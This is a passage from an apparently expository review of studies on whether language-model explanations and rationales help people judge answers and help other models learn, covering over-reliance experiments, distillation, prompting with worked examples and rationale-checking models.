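People judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% for those who saw only the claim. Explanations also cut the time per claim from 2.5 minutes to 1. But people who always copied ChatGPT's verdict would have scored 78%. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanations were less accurate than those who saw only the claim.

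Explanations for both sides reduced this problem, as they did in the false-trust experiment, but people then did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly. ChatGPT could generate a convincing argument for a false claim by inventing a fact. For example, its explanation supporting the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins among baseball managers repeated that he was third, although he was fifth. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations and passages together offer no benefit over passages alone, but with only 16 people in each group, their study could have missed a moderate benefit.

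Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three popular-science articles. The answers gave facts such as where a study took place or what it found, and about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw a language model's explanation.

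The study reports overall accuracy and acceptance, from which the share of accepted errors follows. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that people accept and $b$ the share of wrong ones. Then accuracy is $0.7a + 0.3(1-b)$ and acceptance is $0.7a + 0.3b$, so

$$b = \frac{0.3 - \text{accuracy} + \text{acceptance}}{0.6}.$$

| Support | Seconds per correct judgment | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
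|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 82% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 82% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 69% |

The differences in ordinary accuracy were not statistically significant, but people who saw explanations accepted more than twice as many errors. Most of the harm came from answers that were lists or summaries. For short facts such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

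The design made the explanations especially persuasive. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the explaining model to justify the answer. The study is therefore good evidence about one-sided justifications that people mistake for independent checks. An explanation from a model that tried to check the answer might better help people tell whether it was right.

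### Whether people look at the evidence

In everyday use, people often see an explanation together with links to sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied the explanations and the links separately. The study gave 308 adults eight questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its explanations came from ChatGPT and its links from the AI search engine Perplexity.

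| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and three links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both, but more so for right answers, so people's accuracy improved slightly. However, people already accepted so many wrong answers that this rate had little room to rise. Participants rated the justification equally good whether the answer was right or wrong, at about 5.5 out of 7.

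Links to sources were the only addition that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were correct 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Part of this difference may arise because careful people click more. Most people who clicked still answered incorrectly when Theta was wrong, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

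In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence much easier to reach and found that explanations did not significantly increase over-reliance. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict and how certain the system was. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two evidence documents in the same window, and had to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third no real explanation.

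People used 76.1% of the right verdicts and 39.5% of the wrong ones when they saw explanations of the verdict, 71.4% and 32.1% when they saw explanations of uncertainty, and 72.8% and 35.5% when they saw neither. Balanced accuracy was therefore between 68% and 70% in every group, if choosing more research counts as rejecting the verdict.

People read much more of the evidence in this study. About two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They still read less when given an explanation, opening all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% without one. Other conveniences may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people accepted more faulty recommendations unchanged after an assistant had asked them clarifying questions.

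The result shows that over-reliance isn't an inevitable effect of explanations, but it doesn't prove that evidence prevents it. Every group had the evidence, so Warren and colleagues couldn't compare people with and without it. The 4-point difference between the verdict explanations and no explanation has a margin of error of at least 8 points, so a moderate increase in over-reliance is still possible. Participants could also ask for more research without deciding that the system was wrong. Si and colleagues' participants had to decide, and when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, even with ten passages beside the explanation.

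### Signs of error in the explanation

People without access to sources can still look for faults in the explanation itself. When Si and colleagues' participants saw only explanations and still corrected ChatGPT's errors, their most common reason (41%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

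Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may simply have been easier to get right. People still accepted most of these answers, which is discouraging because they could have found the error by dividing two numbers.

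The layout of the reasoning may affect how easily people find a mistake. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested this with 50 people recruited through university classes. GPT-5 solved the same problems in six formats, and the researchers planted a single mistake in some of the solutions. A false alarm is a participant's report of an error in a solution that had none.

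| Format | Preferred by | False alarms | Found the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer without reasoning steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several chains | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

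The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but participants found far more of the mistakes in plain chain-of-thought. They most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best format for critical evaluation, and it helped them find mistakes, but it also led to the most false alarms. People's preferences are a poor guide to which format will help them check an answer.

The differences in false alarms are weak evidence. Each participant checked only one solution in each format, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% represents about six people at most. The differences in finding mistakes are larger, but the formats were tested on different mixes of questions, because Lim and colleagues could plant mistakes in only two formats for questions that required combining facts from Wikipedia. They also used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format. The study therefore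 tests whether people can find an edited step, which is probably easier than noticing a mistake in a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

### How well checkability explains the results

Fok and Weld's argument fits much of this evidence. People spotted errors better with passages they could compare with an answer than with justifications they had to take on trust. Rewording a justification did little for verifiability, while adding the results of a check improved it. The math students could already judge most answers alone, and justifications did not measurably help them. Si and colleagues' participants gained 15 points from ChatGPT's explanations but were still less accurate than ChatGPT, so they could have gained as much just by deferring to it.

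An explanation that people can check doesn't help if they don't check it. Kim and colleagues' participants had the figures for Brazil in front of them and the links one click away. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating checkability as a matter of degree, depending on the effort required and the reader's motivation and knowledge. An explanation's wording may therefore matter less than where the evidence is and how much of it people have to read.

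With so many conditions, though, it is hard to say in advance which explanations count as checkable. Fok and Weld say Bansal and colleagues' explanations of law-school questions don't allow checking, but Cohen and colleagues' provisional results suggest that explanations can help people on such questions. A supporter of the argument could respond that the newer explanations were easier to check, but that would be persuasive only if someone had measured how easy they were to check before seeing whether they helped.

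## Whether rationales help models

Developers also give rationales to other models. They can include them in a model's training data, put them in its prompt as worked examples, or pass one to a second model that checks the answer. For training and prompting, the usual measure is predictive utility. If $m_R$ is the model with rationales and $m_0$ the same model without them, then

$$\text{predictive utility} = P(m_R(x)=y) - P(m_0(x)=y).$$

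This resembles the formula for human utility, but the rationales often belong to questions other than the one the model has to answer. A model may be given an explanation of why people eat hamburgers with friends and then be asked about basketballs, so any gain depends on what transfers from one question to the other.

### Rationales as extra input

In early experiments, researchers trained a model to answer from the question and a rationale together. Sun and colleagues did this in 2022 with T5-Base on five-choice commonsense questions. The model got 57.0% right when they trained it on questions and answers alone, 78.5% when they added human CoS-E rationales in both training and testing, and about 97% when they used ECQA rationales instead.

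Much of this gain came from label leakage. Sun and colleagues sorted 1,221 CoS-E rationales by whether they give away the answer and whether they add background knowledge. The table compares a model trained with rationales to one trained without them. Both received the rationale at test time.

| What the rationale does | Number of questions | Trained without rationales | Trained with rationales |
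|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the answer and adds knowledge | 82 | 46.3% | 97.6% |
| Only gives away the answer | 547 | 46.8% | 96.3% |
| Only adds knowledge | 59 | 40.7% | 71.2% |
| Neither | 533 | 46.0% | 58.0% |

When the rationales neither gave away the answer nor added knowledge, the trained model was about as accurate as the model that never used rationales, which got 57.0% on the whole set. When they only gave away the answer, the trained model was almost always right, although such rationales contain no reasoning to learn from. The rationales that only add knowledge are the best evidence of a real benefit, but there are just 59 of them.

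For those 59 questions, Sun and colleagues report that including only 5% of the rationales in training improved accuracy by 47% in relative terms, from 40.7% to 59.9%. The starting point is artificially low because it comes from a model that had never seen a rationale in training, and the unfamiliar text lowered its accuracy on the whole set from 57.0% to 46.1%. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the model getting used to the extra text.

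A cleaner test used QuaRTz, a dataset whose questions come with general facts that can't give away the answer. One question asks whether a box of feathers would be lighter or heavier than a box of bricks, and the accompanying fact is that a given volume of a denser substance is heavier. Training with all of these facts raised accuracy from 70.9% to 81.5%. Training with 30% of them or fewer made almost no difference or slightly lowered accuracy.

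Models can also exploit the order of sentences in a rationale. Every ECQA rationale explains the correct option before it rejects the others. A model trained on a few of these rationales answered 93.9% of questions correctly when the test rationales kept this order, but 76.7% when Sun and colleagues shuffled the sentences.

New questions don't come with human rationales, so in practice a model has to write them. When Sun and colleagues used generated CoS-E-style rationales in both training and testing, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 43.9%. With ECQA-style rationales it was 44.6%. The model that wrote the rationales wasn't given the correct answer, so its rationales could support a wrong one, and the answering model had learned to rely on them. With human rationales at test time, the same answering model got 76.7%. The generated rationales were probably also better in training than in testing,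 because the model that wrote them had been trained on human rationales for the training questions.

### Rationales that appear only in training

A model can avoid this problem if it learns from rationales in training but doesn't need them afterwards. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turned this idea into a way of scoring explanations. A student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers, with or without the teacher's explanations, and then predicts the teacher's answers to new questions with no explanations at all. They compare the student to someone who studies past admission decisions before applying to a university. If the committee's explanations are any good, the applicant should get better at predicting its future decisions. With $A$ for the share of new answers the student predicts correctly, the explanation's value is

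$$A(\text{student taught with explanations}) - A(\text{student taught without}).$$

The student never sees explanations of the test questions, so the explanations can't leak the test answers. Leakage-adjusted simulatability tries to correct for such leakage afterwards.

For question answering, Pruthi and colleagues used human explanations that link phrases in the question to phrases in a passage. For "who plays mabel's voice on gravity falls", the annotator links "mabel" to "Mabel Pines" in a paragraph about the actress Kristen Schaal. These links raised the student model's F1 from 28.9 to 37.3 with 500 training examples, and by 5 points with 2,500. In a similar experiment with explanations from a model, the gain was 7.9 points with 250 examples and had disappeared by 16,000. The explanations seem to have provided information that the student model could also have learned from more data.

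The score also depends on how the student uses the explanations. Training the student's attention to follow the links produced the 8.4-point gain. Training the student to predict which words the explanations marked raised F1 by only 0.8, using the same 500 explanations. A low score may therefore reflect a poor teaching method rather than poor explanations.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, applied a similar approach to free-text rationales. This was distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, wrote the rationales, and a T5 model with 220 million learned to produce the answer or the rationale depending on a prefix in its input. Its training loss was

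$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{rationale}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the rationale counts. When someone uses the finished model, it can give just the answer.

This method beat ordinary training on the full e-SNLI natural language inference dataset while using only an eighth of the data. On commonsense questions, it raised accuracy slightly, from 62.2% to 63.3%. Accuracy was only 61.4% when the model had to write the rationale and the answer as a single output. Rationales from a model with 20 billion parameters worked about as well on these questions as PaLM's.

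Training rationales may not have to be readable to help a student model. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) shuffled the words within each training rationale. When the rationale came after the answer, the small model Phi-1.5 was almost as accurate with shuffled words (72.2%) as with normal ones (72.6%). When the rationale came before the answer, shuffling lowered accuracy from 70.8% to 19.4%, presumably because the model then had to write jumbled text before it could answer. So a student model may benefit from learning which words go with a question, without learning any argument that connects them.

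### Training on long reasoning

Developers now often train small models on the long chains of thought that reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 produce, so that the small models learn to write similar reasoning before they answer. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether that reasoning has to be correct.

One experiment used questions about events that happen at the same time. One question asks where else Morus Hasratyan worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. A correct training rationale names the type of time relation and quotes the fact about the museum. An incorrect one names the wrong relation and quotes an irrelevant fact, but is still paired with the correct answer. After training on incorrect rationales, a small Llama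 model quoted a fact about a Royal Air Force college in 1959 but still correctly named the museum.

Bhambri and colleagues report that incorrect rationales didn't consistently lower accuracy, and that correct rationales led to correct answers on only 28% of the test questions. Teaching a model to write a rationale before its answer doesn't ensure that the answer follows from the rationale.

In a companion paper, *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), the same researchers compared four kinds of training rationale: R1's full reasoning, summaries of it, post-hoc explanations based on it, and the short correct rationales described above. R1's reasoning gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models they trained. They also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate the rationales from 1 to 5. R1's reasoning averaged about 3.4 for how easy it was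 to follow and understand, while the short correct rationales averaged about 4.8. However, models trained on the short correct rationales did worse than models trained on any of the other three kinds.

They conclude that developers should separate the text that trains a model from the explanation that users see. The advice is sensible, but the experiment doesn't show that being hard to read makes reasoning more useful for training. R1's reasoning was also longer and came from a much stronger model than the students, so it could have taught them more and given them more computation before each answer. The ratings measure only how understandable people found the text.

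### Worked examples in a prompt

A rationale in a prompt can affect a model's answers without any training. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts with and without rationales. Each prompt included six worked examples, which were questions the model had previously got wrong, shown with their correct answers. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral 7B, all well behind current models.

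The rationales came from people, from the tested model itself, or from an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini). Only ECQA and e-SNLI had human rationales. The table gives average accuracy across the four models, in percent. In the last column, the models received no worked examples, only an instruction to think step by step.

| Task | No rationales | Self-written | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
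|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 | 75.6 |
| e-SNLI | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 | 59.1 |
| Sarcasm | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 | 75.2 |
| True/false logic | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 | 80.6 |
| Judging causes | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 | 64.8 |
| Grade-school math | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 | 80.9 |
| Average | 68.6 | 70.6 | – | 77.0 | 75.6 | 72.7 |

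Dhaini and colleagues conclude that rationales often help, especially ones from an outside model. The averages support this, but nearly nine-tenths of the 8-point average gain from GPT-4o-mini's rationales comes from the sarcasm and logic tasks. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the tasks with human rationales, rationales from any source improved on the prompt without them by less than a point, if at all. Self-written rationales raised the average by 2 points, entirely because of the logic task.

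Who wrote the rationales may also matter less than the table suggests. GPT-4o-mini was both a tested model and an outside explainer, so it sometimes received its own rationales under both headings. On the sarcasm task, it scored 51.2% with its three-step explanations and 80.5% with the rationales it wrote when asked to explain the answer concisely. On the other five tasks, its three-step explanations did slightly better on average. With the same writer, the instructions for writing the rationale evidently made a large difference on one task.

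#### Choosing faithful rationales

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether more faithful self-written rationales make better examples, using two automatic metrics. In the first, the model edits its rationale to support a different answer, and the original counts as faithful if the model then gives that answer. The second averages a similar check with two others, which test whether the rationale contains the answers to questions generated from it and whether the model detects missing key words.

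Choosing the rationales that scored highest for faithfulness on these metrics raised average accuracy by 0.9 and 1.0 points over choosing at random. The 1.0-point gain depends on a single result, a 35-point improvement for Llama 70B on the math problems. Without it, average accuracy would have fallen slightly.

Choosing different rationales also meant choosing different questions as examples. Using those same questions without rationales still raised accuracy on the five non-math tasks by more than 2 points over using randomly chosen ones. Among self-written rationales, those scored least faithful by the editing metric gave the highest average accuracy on these five tasks, 73.7%, compared with 72.0% for the most faithful. These results show little sign that faithful rationales make better examples, though the metrics may be failing to measure faithfulness.

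The two metrics produced opposite labels for 48% of the ECQA rationales. This is a high rate for metrics that use the same kind of check, but part of the disagreement comes from turning scores into yes-or-no labels. The averaged metric has no natural cutoff, so Dhaini and colleagues counted scores at or above the 75th percentile as faithful. If 25% of rationales count as faithful under one metric and 60% under another, the labels must differ for at least 35%, even if both metrics rank the rationales identically. Neither metric's diagnosticity is known, so the disagreement doesn't show which one to trust.

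### Passing a rationale to a checker

Some question-answering systems use one model to propose an answer and another to check it against the evidence. Developers often give the checker the first model's rationale too, hoping it will help the checker use the evidence better. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, tested whether it does on 400 questions that require combining several facts (200 from MuSiQue, 100 from HotpotQA and 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA). For each question, they changed only the rationale and kept the evidence and proposed answer fixed. The checker, a DeepSeek model, gave a final answer and judged whether the evidence supported it.

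The original rationales made almost no difference to accuracy. The checker's final answer matched the reference for 250 of the 400 questions without a rationale and 249 with one. The rationales had little room to help because the checker already had the evidence and a proposed answer. When Zhang and Wu withheld the proposed answer on the HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 64% without the rationale and 68% with it, a difference of four questions that could easily be chance.

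The original rationales also didn't make the checker noticeably stricter. On MuSiQue, it judged 86.5% of answers supported without the rationale and 85.5% with it, although only about half of the answers matched the reference. Some of the mismatches are correct answers in different words, but the checker probably still accepted many wrong ones.

Zhang and Wu then had a model corrupt the rationales, either by replacing a key name, date or place or by changing the argument to support a different answer. The table shows how often the support judgment changed when the corrupted rationale replaced the original. In the neutral prompt, the checker was asked only whether the evidence supported the answer. The main prompt also included an instruction to check the rationale.

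| Change to the rationale | Main prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded, same meaning | 1–4% | 0–2.5% |
| Key detail replaced | 34–55% | 10–17.5% |
| Points to a different answer | 35–51% | 14–22% |

Rewording had little effect, so the checker must have been responding to the content of the corrupted rationales. Final answers changed less often, in 2% to 30% of cases under the main prompt.

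A checker is sometimes right to change its judgment when the rationale is corrupted. If the system will show the rationale to the user, the checker should reject one that contains a false statement, but if the user will see only the answer, rejecting a correct answer because of a bad rationale is an error. In one case, the corrupted rationale described Fiorello La Guardia as mayor of Chicago instead of New York, and the checker rejected an answer that was still correct.

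People examined 48 of the corrupted rationales and found that 42 contained a genuine corruption. Of these 42, the checker rejected a correct answer in 13 cases and accepted the output despite the corruption in 16. In the other 13, the answer itself had changed or rejection was appropriate. In a separate audit, an annotator who didn't know the checker's verdicts agreed with 19 of 20 rejections, but rejected or was unsure about 9 of the 10 corrupted outputs that the checker had accepted. These samples are small, and the researchers chose them to include many difficult cases, so they don't give overall error rates.

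Asking the checker to judge the answer and the rationale separately largely solves the problem of rejected answers. When Zhang and Wu did this on HotpotQA, with a key detail replaced, the checker still judged 90% of the answers supported but only 12% of the rationales sound. A system can then keep a supported answer and discard or rewrite its unsound rationale.

A stronger reasoning model may ignore the rationale altogether. With DeepSeek-R1 as the checker, corrupted rationales changed only 2% to 8% of support judgments. This protects it from bad rationales but also leaves little reason to give it good ones. People who examined 100 unaltered rationales found that 11 misstated the evidence, so bad rationales also occur without deliberate corruption.

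### What a gain in accuracy shows

A rationale can raise a model's accuracy by supplying a fact, giving away the answer, showing what form the output should take, or prompting the model to write more before it answers. Only some of these have anything to do with explaining. Researchers can partly separate them by giving the model rationales that belong to other questions. If $A_0$ is accuracy without rationales, $A_s$ with swapped ones and $A_r$ with the right ones, then

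$$A_r - A_0 = (A_s - A_0) + (A_r - A_s).$$

The gain from swapped rationales, $A_s - A_0$, can't depend on their explaining the examples they accompany.

Dhaini and colleagues ran this test, and the results differ greatly by task. On the sarcasm task, accuracy was 61.4% without rationales, 75.5% with swapped rationales from o3-mini and 81.6% with matching ones. So about 14 of the 20 points gained didn't depend on the rationale fitting its example. A rationale about any pair of sentences may be enough to show the model how to compare two sentences for sarcasm. On the logic task with GPT-4o-mini's rationales, the three figures were 73.2%, 74.5% and 92.6%, so nearly all of the gain depended on the rationale fitting its example. On ECQA, swapping the human rationales made no difference.

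On average, swapping rationales lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on who wrote them, and using rationales from a completely different task lowered it by 7.5 points. Swapped rationales can also confuse a model, so this method may understate how much of the benefit comes from format and extra writing.

Even random highlights can appear to help a model learn. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, a simple student network learned to imitate another model from 4,000 movie reviews. Its accuracy was 71.1% without highlights, 75.8% with random ones and 79.5% with the best real ones. The researchers don't mark the improvement from random highlights as statistically significant, but it is a reason to compare every explanation with a random one as well as with none.

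A rationale can also be good without improving a model's accuracy. Raters in Sun and colleagues' study judged that 86% of ECQA rationales add background knowledge. Yet when Dhaini and colleagues included ECQA rationales in prompts, they didn't improve the models' accuracy, perhaps because the models already had that knowledge. A person who lacked it might have learned a lot from the same rationales.

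Pruthi and colleagues also tested these kinds of highlight on people. Thirty crowd workers studied 40 movie reviews with a model's ratings and highlights, then predicted its ratings of 20 new reviews. Highlights based on the model's attention had taught the student models best, but people who studied them were right 69% of the time, compared with 68% for LIME's highlights and 75% for random ones. The differences were not statistically significant, and with ten people in each group, the study could have missed a real benefit. Still, the results give no reason to expect that the explanations that teach models best will also teach people.
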